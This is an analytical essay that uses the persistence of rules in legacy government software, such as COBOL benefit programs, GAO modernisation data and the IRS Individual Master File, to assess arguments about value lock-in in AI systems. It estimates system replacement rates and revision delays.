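# How long rules built into old software last, and what that shows about value lock-in

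## What lock-in means, and what it is that old software preserves

Many governments calculate taxes, pensions and benefits with computer programs whose oldest parts date from the 1960s and 1970s. Such a program is called a *legacy system*, meaning software still in use although its technology is outdated or hard to maintain. Agencies differ on what counts as outdated or hard to maintain, so two governments that each report a hundred legacy systems may be counting different things.

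Much of this software is in COBOL, a business programming language. Route Fifty's *Government runs on a 64-year-old language. Could AI help change that?* (2023) dates COBOL to 1959 and lists tax processing, Social Security and unemployment insurance among its uses. Only a handful of American universities still teach it. The same article cites a survey's estimate that 800 billion lines of COBOL are in daily production use, though the firm behind the survey, Micro Focus, sold COBOL tools and had a commercial interest in a high figure. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), a paper on generating realistic COBOL for research, describes programs that were once well structured but have since accumulated decades of patches and emergency fixes, often without updates to the documentation.

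A lot of this old software runs overnight, in batches. During the day, clerks and websites collect new claims, wage reports and changes of address. In the evening, a scheduler starts a chain of programs that go through the file record by record, apply the rules to each one, and write out the payments and letters for the morning. COBOL was the standard choice for batch work, according to the Bretton Woods Committee, a group concerned with international finance. A batch schedule can act as a rule even if nobody wrote it as one. If the programs run once a month, for example, eligibility can change only once a month.

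These programs interest people who study the long-run future because some of the legal rules inside them have stayed in force for years after a legislature or court decided to change them. Institutions are now giving similar work to AI systems, which also carry rules, and which carry values more openly than COBOL did. If the old rules lasted, perhaps the new ones will too. How strong that inference is depends first on what "lock-in" means.

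### Lock-in, value lock-in and path dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. The paper defines lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event. So would a moment after which society could only cycle between boom and bust, because a locked-in world can keep changing as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has shrunk.

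*Value lock-in* applies the same idea to the values of powerful actors. Before the event, these actors might come to adopt many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any value outside it. Finnveden and colleagues worry about the version that covers the whole of civilisation and lasts for millions of years.

They chose this wording over an earlier one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. But whether a change is "impossible" depends on who is trying to make it. A legislature can amend a benefit statute in an afternoon and still be unable to alter next month's payments, which a programmer could alter tonight but has no authority to. Defining lock-in in terms of probabilities avoids having to choose whose ability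 counts. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition treats a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess the same as the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best definition available and still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas some of the cases MacAskill most wants to cover involve rulers who could change course and never will. There is also no sharp point at which uncertainty becomes "notable". MacAskill therefore prefers to talk of *path dependence*, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier choices that could easily have gone otherwise, and sets three conditions for the kind that matters over the very long run:

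- the effect could easily have failed to occur, had history gone another way;
- it should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long;
- it should predictably change the expected value of the far future.

An old benefit rule easily meets the condition about contingency. Whether an office in 1968 counted income by the month or by the week may have depended on how its clerks had kept their ledgers. But the rule does not last nearly long enough to meet the condition about duration, and it does not alter the value of the far future, so old software cannot be an example of lock-in in the sense that worries these writers. It can offer a small, well-documented case of one possible mechanism, in which people with full authority to undo an earlier choice find that they cannot do it quickly.

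Lock-in has less sweeping meanings in other fields. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, treats it as a strict form of path dependency in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), it means dependence on a supplier, as when an organisation ties its systems to one platform, its infrastructure to one provider or, more recently, its whole way of producing software to one AI model. Supplier dependence and the persistence of old rules can each occur without the other. A tax agency may be unable to leave its mainframe vendor yet apply new rates every January, while another agency may have moved everything to a modern cloud service and still pay benefits by the rules of 1975.

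### The inference, and who has made it

Set out in steps, the argument from old software runs like this:

1. Rules in government software have lasted for decades, some of them against decisions to change them.
2. AI systems will carry rules and values for institutions in a similar way.
3. So the rules and values that people put into AI systems now may also last, even if people later want different ones.

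The opening claim is historical, so we can settle it by checking dates. The claim of similarity is harder to settle, because it requires that whatever slowed the old revisions will also be present in AI systems. The conclusion goes beyond both claims, from rules to values and from decades to periods longer than any computer system has existed.

People have made similar arguments for fifty years. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that the growth and complexity of the postwar decades could have forced political innovation. He argued that the computer arrived "just in time" to save existing institutions, and even "to entrench and stabilize" them (quoted in Stalder 1999). This bold historical claim concerns pressure for reform in general. An institution that copes with its paperwork has less reason to reform, whether or not any particular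 rule in its programs is hard to change.

Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that legal rules written in code "freeze the future". A statute can use terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith" and leave a court to decide, years later, what they mean in a case that no legislator imagined. To turn a norm into code, somebody must fix its scope in advance, so the enactment, interpretation and application of the law happen in a single step. The programmer can add rules for more circumstances, but there will always be cases that nobody foresaw.

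Hildebrandt's argument explains very well why a program handles a surprising case badly. It explains less about how long the bad handling lasts, since an agency might correct the code within a week, and Hildebrandt allows that courts can still overturn the output where such systems remain under the rule of law. The argument also applies only partly to present-day AI. A language model can interpret the word "reasonable" without anyone having defined it first, but an institution that sets numerical thresholds around a model must still specify in advance what score triggers what action.

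Writers on AI have used other comparisons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) compares AI to the railways and suggests that early decisions about training data and about the limits developers impose after training may leave "foundational imprints" on later models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on economic models of path dependence to describe a loop from institutions to users to AI and back to institutions, in which change becomes slower and slower.

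Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* is the work closest to the argument from old software. It examines whether behaviour that companies choose for today's language models will carry over into far more powerful ones, and describes four ways this could happen. Companies train new models partly on text that older models produced. Their staff have negotiated a written specification of the model's behaviour and are reluctant to reopen it. Users and outside developers build habits and products around what models currently do. The public comes to expect that behaviour and objects when it changes. The essay compares the products developers build on models to programs that rely on internet standards such as HTTP status codes and the JSON data format, which are very hard to change because so many programs depend on them. It does not discuss government benefit software. It tentatively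 predicts that fresh training data will override narrow, easily noticed behaviour, and treats abstract attitudes and goals as the greater concern.

Speculation about the future mostly mentions old code only in passing. Diehl's *Does the Star Trek Computer Run on COBOL?* jokingly imagines a starship whose software rests on centuries of older layers, a fair picture of how programmers see their own trade. The comparison between old software and AI is familiar, but nobody seems to have gathered evidence for it by dating the rules in actual government systems and asking what those dates imply.

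The premise that AI systems have values needs less defence. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the fact that each leading laboratory has a document setting out the values it intends its models to have, and uses that document in training. The paper favours many such documents over one per company, partly to avoid value lock-in. Whether a value persists after its document changes is a separate question. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and the public discussion of it, will spread through the text on which later models train, so future versions of Claude will know if Anthropic changes it. But a model can know what an old rule said without following it, just as a tax clerk can remember last year's rates without applying them.

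### Seven things that can persist

People who say "the system is fifty years old" may mean any of several things, and those things can differ in age. Suppose a benefit office refuses any claimant whose monthly income exceeds 1,200. Its COBOL code contains a line like `IF MONTHLY-INCOME > 1200`, followed by an instruction to mark the claim as denied. The system could then change in three different ways. The legislature could raise the limit to 1,300. Programmers could move the limit out of the code and into a table that office staff can edit, while the law stays the same. Or the legislature could decide that income should be counted by the week.

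| Layer | In the invented case | Limit rises to 1,300 | Limit moves to a table | Law counts income weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The office's mainframe | Same | Same | Same |
| Language | COBOL | Same | Same | Same |
| Program | The code that decides claims | One number edited, wherever it occurs | Edited to look the limit up | Reworked throughout |
| Data layout | One income field per claimant per month | Same | One new table, claimant records untouched | New fields for every week |
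| Structural rule | Income counts by the month | Same | Same | Changed |
| Parameter | 1,200 | Changed | Same number in a new place | Replaced by a weekly limit |
| Value served | Help goes to people with little income | Same | Same | Same |

Raising the limit changes a *parameter*, a number that programmers can alter without touching the program's logic. The change itself is easy, but programmers have to find every copy of the old figure, 1,200, which may also appear in the program that prints refusal letters and the one that reviews old claims. The new number must also fit the space available. If the record allows only four digits for income, raising the limit to 12,000 means changing the data layout too.

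Moving the limit to a table doesn't change the decision any claimant gets. The rule is as old as before, but the next change to the limit will take a few minutes. Someone who looked only at the law, or only at the payments, would miss that the limit had become easier to change.

The switch to weekly income causes the trouble, because the monthly period is a *structural rule*, one built into the program's logic and data layout. The office has never stored weekly income, and its forms do not ask for it. A hurried programmer might try to avoid rebuilding the records by multiplying monthly income by 12/52 to get a weekly average, then comparing that with a weekly limit of 277, which is the monthly limit of 1,200 converted the same way and rounded. Consider two people over a month of four paydays. One earns 500 in the first week and 200 in each of the others, making 1,100. This person receives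 the benefit all month under the old law but loses it for one week under the new law. The other earns nothing for three weeks and then 1,300. This person is refused the benefit for the whole month under the old law but receives it for three of the four weeks under the new law.

The conversion gives weekly averages of 254 and 300, so the program still pays the first person throughout and refuses the second throughout, as it did before. Apart from rounding, this is the monthly test in weekly units, because multiplying both sides of a comparison by the same number doesn't change the result. The statute, the screens and the letters might all refer to weeks while the program still applied the monthly rule.

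The value at the bottom of the table survives all three changes, so we should be careful about drawing conclusions about values from rules. A rule may change completely and still serve the same value. It can also stop serving that value without being changed. If the limit stays at 1,200 for twenty years while prices rise by 3 per cent a year, it ends up worth about 664 in the money of the year it began. The office then turns away people whom its founders meant to help, even though the code is the same.

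The program also contains choices that no legislature made. The statute may leave it to the courts to decide whether a gift from a parent or a loan counts as income, but the people who write the form and the program still have to decide which amounts to request and include in the total. Each decision is a small example of Hildebrandt's act of interpretation, and it can outlast several amendments to the law because nobody knows it is there.

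The economist Robin Hanson made a similar distinction in the blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*. In it, "content" is the part of a system that people can add to or change without changing the rest, and "architecture" is everything else, with a spectrum between the two. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. Hanson was answering the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who had pointed to Linux and the Apache web server as old, repeatedly patched programs that had become more flexible with age. Hanson replied that such systems last because their core design still suits the problem. When a new problem needs a different design, people mostly have to start from scratch.

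If that reply is right and software that resists change gets thrown away, then rigidity shortens a system's life, and the very old systems that remain may be those whose structure happened to suit the law. How far the rules change when software is replaced depends on what goes into the replacement. Agencies commonly ask for *functional equivalence*, meaning that the new program must give the same outputs as the old one. A dispute reported by Insurance Journal (2025) shows why. Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for an investigation into whether a rapid overhaul of the Social Security Administration's code could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people. For the overhaul to succeed, everybody would have had to receive the same money as before. An agency can replace its hardware, language and program in this way and still keep every rule.

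### Revision delay

The age of a system is therefore a poor measure of how firmly it holds a rule. A better one is the *revision delay*, the time between an authoritative decision to change a rule, such as a statute, regulation or court judgment, and the date the software applies the change.

Suppose the invented office has run its program since 1970. The office raises the income limit every year, and each new limit takes effect within a month of the vote. In 2010 the legislature also votes to count income by the week, but the program doesn't do so until 2016. In 2026 the whole system is 56 years old, but its revision delay is one month for the income limit and six years for the accounting period. Someone could cite its age to show that old code is frighteningly entrenched, or the one-month delay to show that old systems adapt perfectly well.

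A rule's age is a misleading sign of lock-in, mainly because rules that nobody wants to change also last. Many tax codes have withheld income tax from wages for generations, mostly because governments like to get the money early, so we can't infer anything about the software from how long the rule has lasted. We can test whether software held a rule in place only when someone with authority has tried to change it. This test also distinguishes choices that people keep because they have thought about them from choices they are stuck with, which Finnveden and colleagues admit their definition doesn't do.

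This measure needs careful interpretation. Legislatures often set a future starting date to give programmers time, so a law passed in March that takes effect the following January has a delay of at least nine months even if everything goes to plan. In such cases, the delay past the legal starting date is more informative, although the agency may have asked for the late date. Staff may also apply a new rule by hand, so claimants can be paid correctly while the software is still out of date. If a change has not reached the software when someone collects the data, the length of its delay is unknown, but leaving it out would bias the average.

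Revision delay also has a more basic limit as evidence about value lock-in. It measures how long a change takes when the people in charge want it but the system is slow to change. In the central cases of lock-in that MacAskill describes, the people in charge largely don't want change and prevent anyone else from making it. We can therefore learn little about a determined ruler from a six-year delay in a benefit office, though slow systems might help such a ruler prevent change.

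A finite delay is also not lock-in by itself. If the weekly rule arrives in 2016, the long-run outcome is still the one the legislature chose, only late. The software would have narrowed the range of outcomes if the change had never come, and in that case there may be no delay to record. If officials tell the minister in 2009 that the system cannot be changed to count income weekly until after the next election, and the minister drops the idea, no statute passes. The monthly rule has then survived more securely than it would have under any six-year delay, but a list of revision delays would not include it.

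## Measuring how long government systems last

A six-year revision delay matters less if the office is about to replace the whole program, because it can build the weekly rule into the new one from the start. It therefore helps to know how long government systems usually last. Averaging the time between systems' start and stop dates would leave out most of the systems people worry about, because they are still running.

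### The systems US agencies most want to modernise

The best public figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 large agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. The replies covered 69 systems and gave ages for 68. The ages ranged from 3 to 60 years, with a median of 25 years, calculated from GAO's table. Six systems were under ten years old, and ten were 50 or older.

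GAO then scored the systems on 16 attributes and picked the 11 systems with the most points as the most critical. These were 23 to 60 years old, with a median of 41. Part of the gap between 25 and 41 comes from the scoring. A system could earn ten points for its own age and ten more for the age of its oldest hardware, and the 11 critical systems totaled only 51 to 60 points each. Their ages therefore partly reflect GAO's scoring rules and shouldn't be read simply as a finding about government software.

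A system's age is also a poor guide to the age of its parts. One of the Treasury's tax-processing systems was 51 years old but ran on six-month-old hardware. An Interior Department system that helps run dams and power plants was 23 years old, and so was its hardware.

The Defense Department manages and pays contracts with the oldest system on the list, which dates from 1964. In March 2000 the department announced that it would retire the system in October 2002, but it missed that date. Officials told GAO that programmers have since made significant changes to the application to keep up with new policies and regulations, while the underlying technology has stayed much the same for lack of money. The same officials expect such changes to take less time on a modern system, so the old technology has slowed the adoption of new rules but has not prevented it.

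### Estimating a lifetime when most systems are still running

If a system is 25 years old and still running when the data are collected, its full lifetime is at least 25 years but otherwise unknown. It could be 26 years or 60. Statisticians call this a *censored observation*. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Leaving out the censored cases and averaging the rest makes lifetimes look too short. GAO's figures give an idea of how much. In June 2019 GAO published an earlier list of 65 systems, and for the 2025 report it asked agencies what had become of each one. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising 28 and were still working on, or had not begun, the other 37. They finished 23 of the 28 after the 2019 report came out, and the median age of those 23 at completion was about 21 years. The 37 unfinished systems had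 a median age of about 29 years by February 2025, so the typical unfinished system was already older than the typical one of those 23 had been when its modernisation finished.

A better method is to estimate the *replacement rate*, the chance per year that an agency replaces a system still in use. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes, this is the hazard rate. Unfinished systems count towards it for as long as somebody was watching them. For the 2019 list, the calculation runs as follows:

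1. Remove the five systems that agencies had finished before June 2019, because a system that has already gone cannot be replaced again. That leaves 60.
2. Subtract the 23 that agencies finished between June 2019 and February 2025. That leaves 37, and 37/60 = 0.617.
3. The period is five years and eight months, or 5.67 years.
4. If the replacement rate *r* is the same every year, the share of systems left after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). So *r* = −ln(0.617)/5.67 = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent a year.
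5. The half-life, the time it takes for half the systems to go, is ln(2)/*r* = 0.693/0.085, or about 8 years.

The 8.5 per cent is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest, and is equivalent to an 8.2 per cent chance of replacement over a full year. Skipping the first step would have given 28 out of 65, and therefore a rate of about 10 per cent and a half-life of 7 years.

We can check the answer by adding up how long each of the 60 systems remained unfinished after June 2019. GAO gives a finishing date for each completed system, sometimes only to the year, and the total is about 270 system-years. Dividing 23 by 270 gives 8.5 per cent again.

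These eight years run from June 2019, whatever the system's age then. On this estimate, a system that was 25 years old in 2019 had an even chance of still being in use at 33. Estimating how long systems last from their first day would require a record of every system that agencies ever launched, including the ones they scrapped in the 1980s.

The table below repeats the calculation for smaller groups. Its last column is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a rough guide to how far off each estimate could be by chance alone.

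| Group in June 2019 | Systems | Finished by February 2025 | Rate per year | Half-life | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those not yet finished | 60 | 23 | 8.5% | 8 years | 5–13% |
| GAO's ten most critical | 10 | 3 | 6% | 11 years | 1–19% |
| Under 20 years old | 25 | 13 | 13% | 5 years | 7–23% |
| 20 years old or more | 35 | 10 | 6% | 12 years | 3–11% |

The figure for the ten most critical systems is nearly useless as a measurement, because three completions out of ten are consistent with a half-life of under 4 years or of more than 50. The figure for all 60 systems is more precise, with a half-life between 5 and 13 years if the systems left the list independently of one another.

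Agencies finished work on about half of the systems under 20 years old and fewer than a third of the older ones. A gap that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in ten even if age made no difference. If the gap is real, a single rate for all systems is too simple, because the older systems leave service more slowly than the average rate.

Agencies expect to go much faster. Of the 37 unfinished modernisations, they planned to complete 17 within two years of February 2025. That would be a rate of about 31 per cent a year, more than three times the rate they had just achieved. At the earlier rate, we would expect them to complete about six. Their past forecasts give some reason for doubt. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services expected to spend about five years replacing the Indian Health Service's patient-records system, which dates from 1969. In 2022 the department moved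 the end date to 2030, and in March 2025 to 2035. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring agencies to plan these projects properly, but as of February 2026 it had recorded no legislative action.

### Who chose the systems, and what counts as finished

For both lists, agencies chose the systems they thought most needed work, which could bias the replacement rate in either direction. A troublesome system may be on the list because earlier attempts to replace it failed, which would make the measured rate too low for government software in general. But an agency might also name a system because a replacement is already under way, which would make the rate too high. GAO built the 2019 list from replies that agencies gave Congress in 2017, which it then asked them to confirm or update. Agencies finished work on five of the named systems before the report came out.

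The agencies' successes also mostly lie outside these lists. For its 2019 review, GAO asked agencies for examples of successful modernisation from the previous five years, and they supplied 94. The Treasury's program for deducting debts from federal payments moved to a new system between July 2011 and November 2014. Between December 2011 and April 2016, the Social Security Administration replaced the mainframe system that recorded who receives benefits on behalf of someone else, and it shut the old one down. These examples have the opposite selection problem because agencies picked them as successes, so averaging them with the worst systems would not give a government-wide replacement rate.

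Any snapshot of running systems also overrepresents long-lived ones. Suppose a government starts two systems every year, one that will last 5 years and one that will last 50. The systems it starts have an average lifetime of 27.5 years. After 50 years, 5 short-lived systems and 50 long-lived ones will be running on any given day. The average lifetime of those 55 systems is about 46 years, but their average age is only about 23, because a running system is on average halfway through its life. Someone studying the running systems could therefore misjudge how long systems last by treating their ages as lifetimes or by assuming they are typical of all the systems the government started.

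We can use the 8.5 per cent rate to check how unusual GAO's list is. If that rate applied to every federal system from its first day, and agencies had started similar numbers of systems every year, half of all running systems would be under about eight years old. Only three of the 68 systems with known ages on the 2025 list are that young. Either agencies mostly named old systems, as we would expect from the question GAO asked them, or old systems leave service more slowly than young ones, or both.

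Agencies also self-report when they have finished modernising a system. The 2025 report lists a Social Security system that was 38 years old in 2019 as completed in January 2025, but also includes it, aged 43, among the 69 systems that still need modernising. The agency may have named it for the second list before finishing the work, since the ages in that list seem to date from 2024. Counting it as unfinished makes little difference, lowering the rate from 8.5 to 8.1 per cent and raising the half-life from about 8.1 years to 8.6.

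Whether a modernisation is listed as completed may not show how much of the old system is still in use. An Air Force maintenance system introduced in 2005 ran partly on COBOL. In 2019, the Air Force planned to move the system to the cloud by September of that year and convert the COBOL to a more modern language later, as funding allowed. The 2025 report lists the modernisation as completed in fiscal year 2020. If that date refers to the move to the cloud, the Air Force changed where the program ran but left much of the program unchanged. Conversely, the Commerce Department's financial system counts as unfinished, although the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, one of the three bureaus due to leave it, switched to the replacement in October 2023.

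Comparing the two lists by name would be less reliable than using the agencies' reports, because systems missing from the second list may still be in use. Only 17 of the 65 systems on the 2019 list appear again in 2025, wholly or in part, but agencies had not finished modernizing 21 of the other 48. They had just named different systems the second time. Ages can also mislead. One Department of Veterans Affairs system is listed as 31 years old in 2019 but 27 in the later report, apparently because the department now listed only a component of it.

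Systems in the same agency also tend to be kept or retired together. In 2015 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began a programme to bring its case management systems onto one platform. Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reviewed the results in *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun, No Legacy Systems Have Been* (2025). The IRS had adopted a strategy for retiring the old systems in September 2021 and had spent about 190 million dollars on the new platform. By April 2025 it had retired none of the 34 systems that met its own definition of legacy. At a rate of 8.5 per cent a year, we would expect it to have retired about nine since September 2021.

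The 34 cases had common causes. In January 2023 the programme's leaders decided to prioritise new features for users over shutting down old systems, and TIGTA also counted four changes of technology leadership and 20 changes of scope. The IRS replied that it had already retired several legacy components. Because one decision can keep dozens of systems running, a sample of 60 systems from about two dozen agencies contains less information than 60 independent cases would. The confidence intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

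### When the definition of "legacy" changes

Counting an agency's legacy systems each year to see whether the number falls doesn't avoid these difficulties. For example, Nextgov's *IRS Doesn’t Know How Many Legacy Systems It Has* (2020) reports that TIGTA found the IRS had no comprehensive definition of a legacy system and did not know how many ageing applications it ran.

The IRS adopted a definition that December. A system was legacy if it was at least 25 years old or used an obsolete programming language, and the agency later added systems that had lost their vendor's support. Even with this simple definition, the IRS miscounted. In a 2024 audit, TIGTA applied the definition and found 344 legacy systems, plus two that the IRS had missed, for a total of 346. The IRS had also counted five systems by mistake because of an error in a database query. The age limit also raises the count over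 time, because a system becomes legacy when it turns 25 even if nothing about it has got worse.

In April 2025 the agency's chief information officer replaced this definition. The IRS's *Infrastructure Currency* (2026), a chapter of the agency's internal manual, now defines a system as legacy if it measurably obstructs the agency's mission by limiting essential functions, increasing operational risk or degrading performance. The definition applies "regardless of system age, programming language, or vendor support status". After an initial review under the new wording, the IRS told TIGTA that many of its compliance applications no longer counted as legacy, although their code had not changed.

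There is a good case for the new definition, because an old program that can easily be updated each year is less of a problem than a newer one that can't. "Limiting functionality" is also closer than age to what a revision delay measures. The weakness is that the agency judges its own systems, and whether a program obstructs a mission is more open to dispute than whether it is 25 years old.

Other agencies define legacy systems differently. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, notes that federal law defines a legacy system as one that is outdated or obsolete. The Defense Department uses the term for a system that it plans to retire within three years. Its contract system from 1964 has no retirement date, so it would not count as a legacy system under that definition. A replacement rate for the systems that do count would mainly measure how well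 the department keeps to its own schedule.

The estimate of 8.5 per cent mostly avoids this problem, because GAO asked about the same systems in 2025 as in 2019, even if their owners had renamed them.

### How long lines of code last

Much better data exist for individual lines of code, because programmers keep a dated record of every change. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia used these records in *Software evolution* (2021) to follow the lines of 89 open-source projects. They measured each line's life from when a programmer added it until somebody deleted it or changed anything except its spacing. In the median project, half the lines had been deleted or changed after about 2.4 years.

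Here too, many lines were still alive at the end, about 30 per cent in the average project. Because programmers had written them at different times, Spinellis and colleagues could not simply divide survivors by the starting number, as we could with the 60 government systems. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which goes through the ages at which lines die and multiplies together the chances of surviving each one. At each such age,

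*S*(now) = *S*(before) × (*n* − *d*)/*n*,

where *S* is the estimated share of lines surviving, *n* is the number of lines known to have reached that age, and *d* is the number that die at it.

In an invented example of ten lines, two die at the age of one year, so the estimated share that survives falls to 8/10, or 0.8. Three more lines are so recent that their records end before the age of two, and the estimator counts them only until then. Of the five lines left, one dies at the age of two, so the estimate becomes 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Treating the three recent lines as survivors would have given 7/10, which is too high, and discarding them would have given 4/7, or 0.57, which is too low.

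A line's chance of dying also changed with its age. Spinellis and colleagues measured this by fitting a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate at age *t* is αλ*t*^(α−1). The risk rises with age if the shape parameter α is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1, which is what we assumed for the government systems. The median α across projects was 0.52, so each doubling of a line's age cut its yearly risk by about 28 per cent.

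This greatly affects how many lines get old. In a project with a median line life of 2.4 years and a shape of 0.52, about 23 per cent of lines would still be unchanged after ten years and about 12 per cent after twenty. With the same median and a constant risk, only 5 per cent would last ten years and fewer than 1 per cent twenty. A project with a short half-life can therefore still contain a good deal of very old code.

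The falling risk has two possible explanations, with different implications for lock-in. Lines may become harder to change as they age, because other code comes to depend on them and nobody remembers why they are there. Or lines may differ from the start, and the badly written ones are removed early, so the risk for the whole group falls with age even if no single line becomes safer. Spinellis and colleagues mention both possibilities, noting that some old lines may have proved their worth and others may have a "don't touch" status. They also found that the developers who removed older lines tended to be more experienced, which fits the idea that less experienced developers left those lines alone. The data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

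We also cannot apply the figure of 2.4 years directly to a benefit office's software. The projects studied were popular, had at least ten years of recorded history and saw changes in at least 85 per cent of weeks. None was written mainly in COBOL, and Spinellis and colleagues warn that their sample leaves out or underrepresents proprietary systems, custom-built systems and those developed under formal processes. Government payroll and benefit programs often fit all three descriptions. The time it took for half the lines to disappear also varied greatly between projects, from less than an hour in one, apparently because of a few very large imports of code, to ten years in another.

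### Why the figures differ so much

Older figures for whole applications fall between those for lines and those for GAO's systems. Zvegintzov (1998), in *Software should live longer*, cites a study in which the applications most important to an organisation had a mean age of 9.4 years, up from 4.75 years in 1980. These are ages of running programs, so they have the problems of any snapshot. The rise was also partly inevitable, since few organisations in 1980 had software more than about twenty years old. The UN Task Team for Scanner Data's *System Age and Updates* surveys the systems that national statistical offices use to calculate price indexes. It hypothesises that tightly interconnected systems built by teams whose members shared little background need a complete rewrite after 6 to 10 years.

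The figures are 2.4 years for a line of code, around 9 years for an important application in the 1990s, a half-life of about 8 years for systems that agencies had already marked for modernisation, and a median age of 25 years for the systems they now complain about most. These figures do not contradict one another, because they describe different events in different populations. Spinellis and colleagues measured from when a programmer wrote the line. The half-life for the 60 government systems is measured from 2019, when most of them were already old. The 25 years is the median age of systems still in use, so their full lifespans will be longer.

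The measured lifespan depends most on the size of the unit. A system counts as surviving while its owners keep any version of it running, but a line counts as gone once someone edits a single character. In the benefit office imagined earlier, raising the income limit from 1,200 to 1,300 would end the life of the line `IF MONTHLY-INCOME > 1200`, although the office would still count income by the month. Renaming the income field would also end it, without changing any rule. Spinellis and colleagues partly dealt with this by also tracking each name, number and symbol separately. These lasted somewhat longer than whole lines, with a median of about 2.9 years, but they are still pieces of text. A monthly accounting period may depend on hundreds of lines, and programmers could rewrite them all over the years and keep the period.

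Replacing the system doesn't necessarily end a rule either. *Software lifetime and its evolution process over generations* (Tamai and Torimitsu, 1992) surveyed how long software lasted and why organisations replaced it, and pointed out that a system's evolution usually continues in the software that replaces it. Between April 2015 and February 2018, for example, the US Air Force converted millions of lines of COBOL in its supply systems into Java, a newer language. In a table of system lifetimes, the old supply system ended in 2018. But conversions of this kind normally aim to make the new code do the same things as the old, so most of the supply rules probably survived and still date from when they were first introduced.

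## Tax systems: yearly changes to the law on programs from the 1960s

The IRS keeps the accounts of individual American taxpayers in a group of programs called the Individual Master File (IMF), which it has been trying to replace since the twentieth century. Over the same period, Congress has repeatedly changed the tax law, and programmers have kept updating the old code to match. We can therefore use the IMF to compare how long it takes to replace a system and how long it takes to change the rules it applies.

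### What the Individual Master File does each night

The IRS's Individual Master File (IMF) began as a system built around magnetic tape. According to Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die*, ten service centres around the country copied paper returns onto tape and sent the tapes to a national computer centre, which kept the accounts. Most sources date the IMF to the 1960s, though Tax Policy Center's *What technology does IRS use* gives 1970.

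The tapes have gone, but the work still runs in batches. In a privacy assessment approved on 7 May 2026, the IRS (2026) describes the IMF as a set of batch programs that nobody uses directly. Each night they do roughly the following:

1. take in the day's returns, payments and corrections and prepare them for posting;
2. post each transaction to the taxpayer's account;
3. analyse the account in the light of what has just arrived;
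4. write out refunds, notices and reports, and send data to other systems.

Suppose a return shows that a taxpayer owes $5,000 for the year and the employer has withheld $6,000. The programs post both amounts, calculate that $1,000 was overpaid, and write a refund record. A tax agency employee who looks at the account the next morning uses a separate system.

Until 2012, the IRS updated most accounts once a week, a schedule left over from the days of tape. It then moved to nightly updates without replacing the old programs, which ended a timing rule that had lasted for decades.

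Parts of the IMF are in COBOL, but the core is in assembly language, whose instructions are close to those the processor carries out, such as copying a value, adding another, or jumping to a different line if the result is negative. Federal News Network puts the assembly code at about 200,000 lines, which is small for such an important system. A line of assembly usually does very little, so a single tax rule can spread over many lines, none of which shows what the rule is for. This seems a better explanation of why the code is hard to translate than the one Federal News Network gives, which is that each line does a lot.

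The hardware is much newer. The IRS runs this code on up-to-date mainframes, as it points out in IRS's *Modernizing tax processing systems*.

### The replacements and their dates

An early effort, Tax System Modernization, stopped and restarted repeatedly and cost billions of dollars, according to Federal News Network. The IRS expected the next one, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), to cost $66 million and be ready by late 2001. It stopped work on CADE in 2009 after spending about $400 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Business Systems Modernization Program* (2024). CADE worked for some taxpayers and processed about 40 million returns in its last year, while the Individual Master File (IMF) handled the rest.

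CADE 2 followed immediately, with three planned phases. The IRS revised the programme's cost, schedule and scope seven times between 2016 and 2019, according to GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021). The IRS also narrowed the goal from replacing the whole IMF to replacing its core functions.

| Date of the plan | What the IRS or its officials expected | What happened |
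|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | All individual filers on CADE within two or three years, with the IMF to close later | The IRS stopped CADE in 2009 |
| About 2010 | Second phase of CADE 2 by January 2014 | It slipped to 2016, to 2020, to no date at all, and then to 2023 |
| June 2021 | IMF fully retired by 2030 | The IRS suspended the work in 2022 and the date became unknown |
| April 2023 | IMF retired by fiscal year 2028 | The IRS paused its modernisation programmes in March 2025 |

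Route Fifty's *IRS to upgrade file system gradually* (2000) is the source for the 2000 goal, and IEEE Spectrum's *IRS Warned Congress of "Catastrophic System Failure"* is the source for the delays to CADE 2 in the middle rows. Between 2000 and 2023, the target date for getting individual taxpayers off the old system slipped by about 25 years, so the IRS was slightly further from finishing in 2023 than it had thought it was in 2000.

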